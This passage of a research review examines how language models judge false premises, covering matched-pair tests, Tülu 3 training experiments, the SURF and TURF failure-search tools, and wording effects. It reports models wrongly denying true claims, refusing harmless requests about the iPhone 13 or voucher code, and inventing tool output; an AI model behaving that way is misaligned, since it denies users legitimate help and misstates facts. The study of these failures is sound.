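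A detector can still rely on how often two terms appear together. "Bill Gates" and "software" co-occur far more often than "Edison" and "software", just like the racecar and "fast". Association is hard to separate from knowledge here, since people usually write about inventors and their inventions together. Kocijan and colleagues point out that Levesque's rule is similarly hard to apply, because how often words co-occur depends on which texts one counts.

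Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that association matters. They made six false versions of each true question, using replacement names that varied in how closely they were related to the subject and the correct answer. In a question about where John Lennon died, Liverpool is a plausible replacement because it is another city with links to him, whereas the *Mona Lisa* has no links to him and isn't a place.

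On yes/no questions about the arts, the ten models tested rejected an average of 70% of the false questions when the replacement was linked to the subject and was the same kind of thing as the correct answer, and 88% when neither was true. On the harder questions that presuppose the false fact, the eight models tested averaged 48% and 55% respectively. The models may have relied on association, or they may have been surer of their facts when the alternative was absurd. Either way, a test with many far-fetched replacements will make detectors look better than one with plausible replacements.

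Swaps can also produce odd sentences that give the answer away. In a trial run, Zhu and colleagues replaced the object of the triple (Daredevil, present in, Daredevil) with Czechoslovakia. The program replaced the name everywhere, so the question became "Is Czechoslovakia present in the work Czechoslovakia?" They later excluded such triples. A detector that rejects anything strange would get these pairs right for the same reason that a program could solve the sentence about women and pills. In *MultiHoax*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) criticise the multi-hop questions in Syn-QA2 partly because the swaps can make the phrasing unnatural.

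They also object that it can be unclear whether a swapped question has a false premise or one that nobody can verify. Daswani and colleagues acknowledge that sources usually record the relations that exist and rarely state that two people are unrelated. To label the question about Ranbir Kapoor and Aamir Khan, a checker has to infer from the lack of any record that they are unrelated, but a distant link by marriage could easily go unrecorded.

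Even a label written by a person can be debatable. The FalseQA annotator explained the tennis question by saying that modern tennis did not exist in the 12th century. But the 1200s are the 13th century, and people in medieval France played an early form of tennis.

Wrong labels lower the score of even a perfect detector. If 5% of the premises labeled false are in fact true, its pair accuracy would be 95%. A rule that gives both questions in a pair the same verdict would still score zero, because their labels remain opposite.

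### Contrast sets and their critics

Matched pairs are a special case of contrast sets, which Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) describe in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They argue that a test set usually has the same gaps as the training set, because the same people wrote both in the same way. Filling every gap is impossible, so they recommend that experts make small edits to some of the test examples, usually changing the correct answer. A model passes a contrast set only if it gets the original and all the edited versions right.

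They did this for ten datasets, and the models did worse on the edited examples in all ten. One of the clearest cases was a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting at "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser was right on 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones, but it got both versions right in only 17.3% of cases. It seems to have mostly relied on the words "demanded talks with" and ignored what followed. A premise detector that relies on "When did X invent" would show the same pattern.

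To check whether the edited examples were harder, researchers who hadn't written the edits answered at least 100 original examples and their edited versions from each of four datasets. They scored 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points lower on the edited versions, while the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points on the same datasets.

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". Failing one shows that a model hasn't learned the task properly, but passing doesn't show that it has, because nobody can write every relevant variation. The Winograd challenge supports this caution. By 2019, trained models were getting more than 90% of its sentences right, yet Kocijan and colleagues, who include some of the test's creators, conclude that success on it doesn't demonstrate common-sense reasoning. Elazar and colleagues found that some of the sentences contained cues.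 RoBERTa picked the right noun 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, when given only a fragment such as "because it is too large".

Editing can also add new cues. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) examined how strongly individual words predicted the labels in two of the earlier contrast sets. In the film review set, every edit reversed the label, and words predicted the labels about as strongly in the edited reviews as in the originals. In a set of yes/no questions about short passages, a little under half of the edits involving a typical word changed the answer, and most of the cues disappeared. They recommend that edits change the label about half the time, and that the choice of words to edit not depend on whether the label changes. They admit that human editors can't fully meet the assumptions behind this advice.

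In FalseQA, every edit turns a false premise into a true one. If annotators often did this by adding a recent year, as in the tennis pair, a recent year would predict a true premise. To counter this, a developer could add edits that leave the premise false, such as replacing Edison with Isaac Newton in the question about software, or changing the tennis question's date to 1250.

Training a model on the pairs carries a related risk. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) shows that when the edits change only some of the features that matter, a model can learn to ignore the others. For instance, if every swap changes only the inventor, the model may give too little weight to the invention.

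Results on pairs may also fail to predict what a model does in ordinary use. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, tested translation systems by comparing the probabilities they assigned to a correct German sentence and an altered one. In one test, the altered sentence replaced a noun with "Ding" ("thing"). Small systems trained to imitate larger ones gave the altered sentence the higher probability 5.3% of the time, although such errors were very rare in their own translations. When the researchers built the pairs from machine translations instead of human ones, the figure fell to 1.3%.

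Their criticism applies less directly to false-premise pairs, because the detector judges each question separately instead of choosing between two sentences. But many tests ask a model whether a question contains a false premise and accept only "yes" or "no", which is not how people use a chat assistant. Daswani and colleagues found that models handled their questions better when answering them than when classifying them. A low yes/no score may therefore underestimate how often a model would correct the user in a normal reply.

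## What do models learn when one question format is always rejected in training?

Matched pairs can reveal a shortcut, but they don't show where the model learned it. To find out, researchers need to change the training data, retrain the model and see whether its behaviour changes. Outsiders can rarely do this with commercial models because the developers keep their data private. They can with Tülu 3, because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), released the data along with the model. Murray and colleagues used Tülu 3 to run the most direct experiment on what a model learns from a format that is always rejected.

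### 250 rebuttals among 939,344 prompts

Ai2 built Tülu 3 from Llama 3.1, which had learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Post-training adds this ability. Its first stage, supervised fine-tuning, uses prompts paired with the desired replies. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports that this stage used 939,344 prompts from 19 datasets, most of which targeted a particular skill such as mathematics or coding.

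One of the datasets, CoCoNot, supplied 10,983 prompts that a model should not simply comply with. They include incomplete requests, requests the model cannot carry out, and requests that treat it as a person. CoCoNot also contains the about 250 false invention questions, with replies such as "James Watt did not invent the airplane".

These 250 questions make up about 2% of CoCoNot and one in every 3,750 training prompts. The model trained on the data twice, so it saw about 500 such rebuttals among nearly 1.9 million examples. That was enough for it to learn the format. When Murray and colleagues asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 replied that he did not invent it.

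The model can learn to reject invention questions even though they are a small share of the data, because coding problems give it no reason to answer them normally. An even smaller part of the data had a similar effect. Tülu 3 learned from only 220 prompts that Ai2 had made it, and then sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models too.

Murray and colleagues call this problem "chunky post-training". Developers assemble the data from separate chunks, each with its own purpose, and may never check what patterns the whole collection contains. Each invention question is paired with the right reply, but the collection doesn't show when a question in that format should be answered rather than rejected.

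CoCoNot addresses the general risk by including contrastive prompts, which resemble those a model should decline but deserve a normal answer. Lambert and colleagues found that such prompts helped stop Tülu 3 from refusing safe requests. It is unclear whether any of them are about true inventions. If some are, there were too few to prevent the denial about Franklin.

The replies may also have contributed, since they follow their own pattern ("X did not invent Y"). *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gives some related evidence from safety training. It added "Thank you for asking!" to the start of training replies that consisted only of a rationale. Models trained on the altered replies refused more harmless requests than models trained on the originals, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. The experiment tested the form of replies rather than questions, so it only suggests that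 stock wording in the rebuttals could make the shortcut easier to learn.

### Changing the number of examples

The denial about Franklin could have had another cause. Llama 3.1 might have been unsure who invented the lightning rod, for instance, or some other part of the data might have made the model argumentative. Murray and colleagues tested the role of the invention questions as follows:

1. They varied how many false invention questions, each with a rebuttal, went into the training data.
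2. For each of several amounts, they also varied how many true invention questions, each with a normal answer, went in.
3. They trained a separate model on each combination.
4. They asked each model about true inventions in the same format and measured how often it denied them.
5. They repeated the first step with the CoCoNot dataset left out of the rest of the data.

The models denied true inventions more often when the training data contained more rebuttals. Removing rebuttals or adding true questions with normal answers reduced these denials, which is strong evidence that the imbalance in the data caused them. If the models had learned to check who invented what, changing the number of examples should not have changed their answers about Franklin.

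Every model rejected more than 90% of false inventions, so a test of only false-premise questions would have shown little difference between them. Pair accuracy would have shown a much larger difference. For example, if one of these models denied 40% of true inventions, its pair accuracy would be between 50% and 60%.

The extra rebuttals probably also did users more harm than good. They can't have raised the hit rate by more than ten points. If 13% of invention questions have a false premise, the same share as in the chatbot questions that Wang and colleagues labelled, a 1.5-point rise in the false-alarm rate would cancel out even a ten-point gain.

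Leaving out CoCoNot lowered the rate at which models denied true inventions. The dataset's other prompts, most of which have nothing to do with inventions, seem to have made the model more likely to contradict people in general. Murray and colleagues call this tendency the model's background "rebuttiness". A developer therefore can't predict the effect of the invention questions from those questions alone, because the same 250 examples may do more harm in a training mix that already contains a lot of pushback.

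Some of the denials may come from the format and others from a general response bias toward "no", whatever the question. It is also possible that the model checks the claim but requires more certainty before accepting it. This seems unlikely to explain the Franklin example, since Franklin is among the most famous inventors in history, but it could explain denials of obscure inventions.

The experiment varied the number of examples but not their wording, so it doesn't show which feature of the questions the model picked up. It could be the words "When did", the verb "invent", the topic of inventions, or some combination. To separate these, researchers would have to ask about the same real inventions in other ways, such as "What year did Franklin's lightning rod first appear?"

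A simpler case supports the idea that a model copies such patterns in proportion to the data. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to maths problems with "I hope it is correct". Murray and colleagues traced this to more than 100,000 training examples, mostly two-part problems, and found the phrase in 93% of the replies to two-part problems. The model never used the phrase when they trained it with the phrase removed from all the replies, and its use varied with the mixture when they mixed replies with and without it. This result is easier to interpret than the one about inventions because it involves no fact to check and no general tendency to disagree.

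*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the same pattern using a different method. A sparse autoencoder breaks down a language model's internal activity into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. The researchers applied one to 10,000 examples from Tülu 3's training data and looked for features of the prompts that tended to occur with particular features of the replies. They found that replies to mathematical prompts tended to include "hope". When they checked the models, Tülu 3 had picked up the phrase, while Meta's own assistant version of Llama 3.1 never used it.

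### Searching for unwarranted rebuttals

A model might also wrongly contradict people outside the invention format, and a tester can't think of every such case in advance. Murray and colleagues built a program called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) to search for these cases. It needs only the model's replies, so it also works on commercial models. The tester writes a rubric describing the unwanted behaviour, which here is telling people they are wrong when they are right.

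SURF has a large list of attributes that a prompt can have, such as "The query is in Russian". A language model compiled this list from Tülu 3's training prompts. In each round, the program does the following:

1. It picks up to five attributes at random, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. It typically does this 360 times.
2. It sends the prompts to the model under test.
3. A judge, which is another language model, scores each reply from 0 to 100. Scores above 70 are for clear failures.
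4. It keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all the rounds so far and uses them to decide which attributes to pick more often in the next round.

An attribute's weight is the sum of the scores of the saved prompts that have it. Suppose the program has saved three prompts:

| Score | Attributes of the prompt |
|---|---|
| 90 | About an invention; very short |
| 80 | About an invention; names a scientist |
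| 40 | Very short; in Russian |

"About an invention" gets a weight of 90 + 80 = 170, "very short" gets 130, "names a scientist" 80 and "in Russian" 40. The weights total 420, so the program would pick the invention attribute about 40% of the time and the Russian one about 10%. If prompts about inventions keep scoring well, they will soon dominate the search.

A single search can get stuck on one kind of failure, so Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 in parallel and combined the best results. In one of the clearest failures, the model was asked, "Remember Article 33 of China's Veterans' Law?" and called the question a fabricated attempt to trick it. That reply scored 91. In another case, someone mentioned studying at Stanford with a Dr. Michael Chen, and the model objected that the name was suspiciously generic, a reply that scored 73.

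The table gives the share of the final 75 outputs for each model that broke the rule against unwarranted rebuttals.

| Model | Outputs with an unwarranted rebuttal |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 13% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% |

These error rates come from a deliberate search for failures, so they don't measure how often ordinary users would come across one. Each search usually ran for 5 to 15 rounds, so 15 parallel searches at 360 prompts a round each would have tried between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts. The 75 outputs are the worst the program found among them. Haiku's 52% therefore means that the program easily found dozens of prompts that Haiku wrongly rebutted (it also denies some correct sums).

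Even the table's comparisons between models need some caution. The attributes came from Tülu 3's training prompts, so the search was probably better at finding that model's weaknesses than the others'. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, also had the lowest score and may have graded replies like its own more leniently. All the commercial models date from late 2025, so their successors may behave differently.

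The rubric mistakenly lists "When did Eli Whitney invent the light bulb?" as a question whose premise is true or at least plausible, so a judge following it would count denying the premise as a significant violation. Whitney, who is known for the cotton gin, died in 1825, decades before a practical light bulb existed. The model's reply in the example still deserves a bad score, because it wrongly credits the light bulb to an enslaved man. This one mistake probably had little effect on the results.

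The failures were repeatable. Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, covering several kinds of behaviour, and had each prompt reworded in 20 ways without changing its substance. They collected 100 replies to every version. Apart from the search for unnecessary mathematics, the average failure rates were mostly in the tens of percent, and rewording the prompts lowered them only slightly.

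### Tracing a rebuttal to its training examples

A second program, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), starts from a bad reply and looks for the training examples that might explain it. Beforehand, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every reply. TURF then sorts the prompt descriptions by meaning into 25,000 groups, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same feature.

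For the denial about Franklin, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. One language model describes the reply without knowing what is wrong with it. A second one, which has the rubric, picks the descriptions most responsible for the failure, such as "denies that a person invented something".
2. TURF finds the 1,000 descriptions of training replies that are closest in meaning to each of these.
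3. It looks up the prompts that went with those replies and counts how often each group of features occurs.
4. It checks which features the Franklin question shares with them, and names the one with the highest count as the likely trigger. Here that might be "asks when someone invented something".

The first step uses two language models because a single model that knew the rubric tended to give useless descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions".

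Murray and colleagues used TURF to explain why Tülu 3 sometimes writes unasked-for computer code. The likely trigger was formal and elaborate vocabulary, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. For example, the word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. For the false claims about Ai2, the trigger was a question about who created an AI model. Its count was lower, at 212, but still high given that only 220 prompts in the data were about Tülu 3's identity.

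However, TURF doesn't compare these counts with how common each feature is in the data overall. A feature that most prompts share, such as being in English, could get a high count for almost any behaviour. Its results are therefore best treated as suggestions for which examples to remove or add in an experiment like the one on inventions. A keyword search may be enough for failures that involve a rare name. Murray and colleagues used one to explain Tülu 3's refusal to discuss the iPhone 13.

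### The effect of earlier text

The shortcut was weaker when other text came before the question. Murray and colleagues placed up to about ten example exchanges before questions about true inventions. Some examples showed correct answers about true inventions, some showed rebuttals of false ones, and others were unrelated. In every case, Tülu 3 denied fewer true inventions than it did with no examples.

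Putting ten rebuttals before the question produced fewer denials than asking the question alone, though more than some of the other examples did. This is odd, since ten denials in a row might be expected to encourage another. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to reject a short invention question on its own, as it appeared in training, and that any earlier text makes the situation less familiar. If so, the cue includes both the wording of the question and the absence of anything before it.

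This could help explain why ordinary tests missed the problem. Lambert and colleagues measured factual knowledge with PopQA, a test in which the model sees 15 worked examples before each question. When they removed the safety data from the smallest model's training, its PopQA score barely changed, from 29.3 to 29.5. They concluded that the safety data had little effect on other skills. But a test that puts 15 examples before every question is a poor way to detect a habit that earlier text suppresses, even if some of the questions were about inventions.

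Commercial assistants usually also have some earlier text, a system prompt containing the developer's instructions. Murray and colleagues repeated their searches on Claude models with the system prompts that Anthropic publishes and found far fewer failures, which were also harder to reproduce. They couldn't tell whether the drop came from having more text or from the instructions on how the model should behave. People who send questions through the API without a system prompt may therefore see more false alarms than app users.

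### Later training and larger models

The experiment with invention questions covered only supervised fine-tuning, but Tülu 3 goes through two more training stages. The first, preference tuning, uses pairs of replies to the same prompt to make the model more likely to write the better one. The second, reinforcement learning, rewards the model when a program can verify that its answer is correct. Murray and colleagues observed Tülu 3's failures in the finished model, so these stages evidently didn't eliminate the denials. The researchers did not measure whether the denials became more or less common during these stages.

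They did measure how later training affected three other learned patterns in the smallest version of the model. One was giving very short answers in Malay and Indonesian, and another was omitting any introduction to code when the prompt contained the phrase "Write a Python function". Later training strengthened some of the patterns at some stages and weakened others, with no clear trend, but none of them disappeared.

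The language model Tülu 3 learned to use the Python library SymPy when a maths problem contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. It could not run the library, so it made up the output. Adding LaTeX to problems made it use SymPy 50% more often and lowered its accuracy. This happened even after the last stage of training, which should have corrected the habit because it used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to maths problems.

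This evidence about inventions is only indirect, and the later training stages could plausibly strengthen or weaken the model's habit of rebutting such questions. According to Lambert and colleagues, the CoCoNot prompts were also available for preference tuning, which could reinforce the habit. But the prompts for that stage also drew on a collection that includes FalseQA, whose false-premise questions have true-premise counterparts, and these might weaken it. The final stage rewarded only maths and following precise instructions, so it did not directly discourage the model from denying that Franklin invented the lightning rod.

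The evidence on size is also indirect, because Murray and colleagues again measured three patterns other than the invention format. They compared versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), all with the same data for supervised fine-tuning. The smallest model followed the patterns most consistently, but the larger ones had clearly learned them as well. However, more factual knowledge doesn't help a model set the length of its answers in Malay, but it might help with questions about inventions. A larger model could have learned more firmly that Franklin invented the lightning rod, and so be less likely to deny it.

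## Do the opening words, grammar or topic of a question sway the verdict?

The Tülu 3 experiment did not show whether the model was reacting to the opening words, the grammar or the topic of "When did X invent Y?". Other studies give some evidence on each.

Opening words clearly affect verdicts, but the evidence doesn't show which training data cause this. One training experiment tested grammar tied to a topic, but its models completed facts and did not judge premises. The main evidence on topic alone is a correlation between a few training examples and a model's refusals.

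### One true sum in many wordings

The most detailed evidence on opening words comes from Claude Haiku 4.5's denials of correct sums. Murray and colleagues worded a question about one true sum, 2+5=7, in about 50 ways and asked Haiku each version 20 times. The table gives some of the results.

| Question | Share of replies saying "no" |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Does 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
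| Is the statement 2+5=7 true? | 90% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Will 2+5=7? | 20% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Isn't 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Can 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |
| 2+5=7? | 0% |
| 2+5=7, correct? | 0% |

The first word strongly affects the verdict. Haiku always denied "Is 2+5=7?" but never denied the versions that began with "Can" or "Isn't" or left out "Is". These differences are far too large to be chance. Even a model that denied the sum 14% of the time would give 20 replies without a denial only about 5% of the time.

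But no simple rule about openings fits all the results. "Is it true that 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" mean the same thing, yet Haiku never denied one and always denied the other. Putting brackets around 2+5 stopped the denials, even though the first word stayed the same. Writing the 2 as 2.0 made no difference, but writing the 5 as 5.0 cut the denial rate to 5%. Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in the syntax or formatting.

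The numbers in a sum also matter. When Murray and colleagues varied them, Haiku denied most small sums but tended to accept those with two equal numbers, and some in which one number was twice the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same mistake, but less consistently.

For a few wordings, "no" is the right answer. Haiku said "no" every time to "Is 2+5≠7?", which is correct, and 85% of the time to "Is 2+5 not 7?", which is defensible. "Is 2+5≠7?" and "Is 2+5=7?" make a good matched pair because they differ in one symbol and need opposite answers. Haiku always said "no" to both, so its pair accuracy is zero.

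Murray and colleagues reported no false sums in the wordings that Haiku got right. Haiku never denied "Can 2+5=7?", but it might also accept "Can 2+5=8?", so it is hard to know whether "Can" makes it more accurate or just more likely to say yes.

These questions ask about the sum rather than presuppose it, so the test shows that tiny changes in wording can reverse a verdict on a claim, but not that the same changes would make Haiku reject a premise.

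### A lean towards "no"

Haiku's denials could be an extreme case of a common response bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), switching English questions from neutral options labelled A and B to "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar difference between yes/no and multiple-choice questions that test the same knowledge.

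Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, measured this bias towards "no" in eight models, including Haiku 4.5 and the newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They asked about up to 105 short moral stories in six languages, wording each question in two opposite ways, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?" An unbiased model would condemn Finn equally often under both wordings. On average, the models were 22 percentage points less likely to give a verdict, such as "wrong", when the question named that verdict than when it named the opposite. The lean towards "no" appeared in every combination of model and language.

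Negative questions such as "Isn't 2+5=7?" are harder to score. "Yes" normally means that the sum is right, but it can also mean "yes, it isn't". Huang and colleagues compared the first word of each reply with the full sentence, using a fixed rule for what "yes" and "no" should mean. The two conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. A plain question can produce a conflict too, as in Haiku's reply about 5+8=13, but the higher rate for negative questions makes it safer to read the whole reply when testing a detector with them.

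The bias also varies between models. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested ten models on twenty moral dilemmas and separated the verdict itself from a preference for the word "yes" or "no" and a preference for whichever option comes first. The mix of these differed between models, so Haiku's pattern may be a poor guide to other models.

### Do newer models still react to wording?

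A search found no repeat of the sum test on models released after Haiku 4.5. Newer models still react to small changes in wording, at least on questions with no right answer. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models to approve personal choices, such as a name for a cat. Parikh asked each model about both options in turn, so its preference between them cancelled out.

"Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew more agreement than "Luna is the better choice, right?" in 103 of the models, and the average difference across the panel was 27 points. Many newer models also agreed less with the "right?" version than with the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?", by 28 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. This second comparison is less reliable because the size and sometimes the direction of the difference changed when Parikh reworded the neutral question.

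When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models. The "right?" construction therefore seems to lower agreement because of its wording, not because it shows that the user wants agreement.

The effect of such an ending also seems to depend on the subject. Haiku 4.5 agreed with 24% of the neutral questions about personal choices but only 4% of those ending in "right?". With the sum, dropping "Is" and ending with "correct?" had the opposite effect, and Haiku went from always denying it to never denying it. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, since Parikh allowed only one-word replies, but they make it unlikely that a given phrase always pushes the verdict the same way.

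Parikh also tested four openly released models at different stages of training. Before post-training, they agreed about equally with "maybe?" and "right?". Afterwards, they agreed more with "maybe?" by 10 to 28 points (22 for the smallest Tülu 3). This is good evidence that post-training creates the sensitivity, though it doesn't show which examples are responsible.

### Asking about a claim or taking it for granted

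Models are often less critical of a claim when the question takes it for granted. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) tested Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, on falsehoods about 25 facts, presented in five ways. When the question presupposed the falsehood and asked about something else, the model went along with it for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, it did so for one to four, depending on the wording. The model correctly answered all 20 control questions, which had true premises, but a model that never objects to a premise could do the same.

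Larger models show a similar difference. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models on false statements about academic subjects, either asking whether the statements were true or asking for reading material on them. The models generally objected less often when asked for reading material, although the difference was smaller for two Qwen models. They also objected less when the user attributed a statement to a textbook than when the user attributed it to a friend.

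Wording that makes a model accept more false claims may also make it accept more true ones. Sathyanathan and colleagues phrased each of about 13,000 claims at five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Stronger wording led models to agree more often, whether or not the claim was true. This looks like a shift in response bias, because merely getting worse at checking facts would not make a model accept more true claims.

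However, the two strongest versions asked for a report or an article, so they changed the task as well as the wording. At the strongest level, even the reasoning models failed to challenge 37 to 70% of the false claims, but some models may have been following an instruction to argue one side.

A search found no direct comparison of how detectors treat "why" questions and how they treat "when" and "who" questions. Such a comparison is difficult partly because changing the opening can change the premise. "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" and "Why did James Watt invent the airplane?" both presuppose that he invented it, but "Who invented the airplane?" presupposes only that somebody did. "Who helped James Watt invent the airplane?" restores the false premise but adds the assumption that he had help.

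"When" and "why" are easier to compare. A tester could ask both kinds of question about Watt and about Orville Wright. If the detector rejected more "why" questions than "when" questions about both men, it would be using the opening word as a cue. If it did so only for Watt, where the premise is false, it would be better at catching false premises in "why" questions.

### Grammar tied to a topic

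A model may also learn to associate a particular grammatical pattern with a particular topic. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied this using part-of-speech templates, which record the order of word types but not the words themselves. "Where is Paris located?" and "Whereabouts is Rome situated?" both have the template adverb, verb, name, verb.

Shaib and colleagues built 21,606 training examples from Wikipedia-based facts in four domains: places, people, organisations and creative works. Each domain had its own template, worded vaguely because a word such as "located" would have given the domain away. For example, a fact about a country took the form X "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" Y. They trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, to supply the second name.

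To separate grammar from domain, they tested facts in their usual template and in one from another domain. For example, a fact about a country might appear in the template for musical or literary genres. They also changed the words within each template and wrote paraphrases with different grammar. The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model.

| Wording | Usual template | Another domain's template |
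|---|---|---|
| As in training | 92% | 51% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 43% |
| Antonyms | 90% | 49% |
| Random words of the same kinds | 22% | 27% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 75% | 63% |

Switching the template cut the model's accuracy on the trained wording by 41 points. A larger model did no better, falling from 94% to 40%. Replacing words with antonyms in the usual template made almost no difference, so the model gave the familiar name even when the sentence meant the opposite. But replacing them with random words cut accuracy to 22%, even though the sequence of word types stayed the same. The model evidently needed some familiar or sensible words as well as the grammar.

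Shaib and colleagues controlled the training data, so their evidence is stronger than a correlation found in an already trained model. But their main results don't compare these models with ones trained on the same facts with every template used in all the domains. That comparison would show how much of the drop comes from tying each template to one domain.

The vague wording is also a problem because a sentence saying that Paris has an established relationship with something could end in many ways. In training, only the template part of the wording indicated which kind of fact to give, so relying on it was sensible. But "When did Benjamin Franklin invent the lightning rod?" specifies exactly what the user wants to know, so a model that denies its premise because of the grammar is ignoring information it has.

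Shaib and colleagues also tested public models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection that pairs examples with fixed templates. One task was judging a tweet's sentiment. For each example, they called a template "in-domain" if the model answered correctly with it and "cross-domain" if it didn't. They then replaced words in the templates with synonyms.

| Model | In-domain, with synonyms | Cross-domain, with synonyms |
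|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 33% |

This method could produce a gap even if the training data contained no link between grammar and topic. If some templates are confusing, a model would tend to fail on them both with the original wording, which puts them in the cross-domain group, and with synonyms. Some of the groups also appear to be very small, since all of GPT-4o-mini's in-domain scores on this task are consistent with multiples of one-eighth.

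Shaib and colleagues could confirm training on these tasks for only one of the four models, OLMo-2-7B. They call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, and they did not test reasoning models.

The idea of crossing grammar with topic would still be useful for premise detectors. Suppose a model denies that Franklin invented the lightning rod. A tester could try four questions, all with true premises:

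| | Inventions | Paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Usual grammar | When did Franklin invent the lightning rod? | When did Leonardo paint the Mona Lisa? |
| Different grammar | What was the date of Franklin's invention of the lightning rod? | What was the date of Leonardo's painting of the Mona Lisa? |

A model that relies on the grammar or the opening words would reject both questions in the top row. One that relies on the topic would reject both questions about the lightning rod. A model that rejected only the top-left question would be relying on a combination of these cues, as OLMo 2 seems to have done with its templates. The tester would need many such sets of questions, because a model might also react to a particular name.

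### Topic alone

Tülu 3 refuses a range of harmless questions about the iPhone 13. After SURF found these refusals, Murray and colleagues searched the training data for the phone's name and found several examples whose replies declined to give technical details about it. The examples were apparently meant to teach the model not to reveal confidential information, but it seems to have learned to refuse questions about the iPhone 13 instead. The phone came out in 2021 and the underlying Llama 3.1 has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, so the phone wasn't too new to be in Llama 3.1's training data.

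This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation. Murray and colleagues reported retraining the model without the invention questions, but not without these examples. It is also unclear whether the cue is a topic. If Tülu 3 refused questions about the iPhone 12 or Samsung phones too, that would suggest the cue is phones in general, whereas refusing only questions that contain "iPhone 13" would suggest it is the name. A refusal is not quite a false alarm in the sense used here, because the model can decline to answer without claiming that the premise is false.

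Commercial models also refuse some harmless requests that resemble risky ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with ordinary code for buying vouchers and warned about unauthorised access to financial data. Murray and colleagues attribute the refusal to financial words such as "invoice" and "voucher". They may well be right, but they did not trace it to any training data.

A link between topic and false premises in the data can reflect a real pattern. Yu and colleagues argue that false presuppositions are more common in specialist fields. They examined 48 supposedly unanswerable questions about research papers on language processing and found false presuppositions in a quarter of them. They think experts in the field would find more. A detector could therefore reasonably flag a question in a specialist field on less evidence. But if the topic alone determines the verdict, the detector will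 reject every true premise in that field.

Training data can encourage a detector to judge by topic if the false-premise questions come mostly from one field. In the fine-tuning set for Cancer-Myth, a collection of false-premise questions about cancer, the topic predicts the label. Training a detector on one field and testing it on another would help check for this problem, but a search found no published test of this kind.

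The closest result comes from questions about images. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) generated true-premise and false-premise questions covering thirteen types of premise, such as the colour of an object or the relation between two people. They trained a model on these questions and reported results at three levels: what is directly visible, how things in the image relate, and what takes reasoning or common sense. The share of the model's false-premise verdicts that were correct rose by 1.5 to 2.9 points at each level.

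These gains don't show that the skill transfers, because the training and test questions came from the same automatic process and covered the same types of premise. Training on twelve types and testing on the thirteenth would be more informative, although it would test transfer between kinds of claim, not between topics like medicine and history.

A test across topics should use matched pairs of true and false premises in each topic, because rejecting a true premise and missing a false one can have different causes. Suppose a developer trains a detector on false premises about medicine and true premises about history. If the detector relies on topic, it will reject true premises about medicine and miss false ones about history. It could also miss the false ones because it hasn't learned the relevant history, so the test should include only facts that the model has learned.

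## Do models reject unfamiliar names instead of false claims?

A detector could also reject any question containing a name it doesn't recognise. Entity familiarity is how well a model recognises a name, which is separate from the facts it has learned about the person or thing named. For example, a model may recognise Alfred Nobel's name without having learned that he patented a gas meter.

A detector that relied on whether a name is familiar would reject questions with true premises about obscure people and accept questions with false premises about famous ones. There is some evidence of both errors, and researchers have found internal signals of familiarity that affect whether a model answers. But most of the studies measured whether models decline to answer, and a model can decline without calling the premise false.

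### Crossing familiarity with truth

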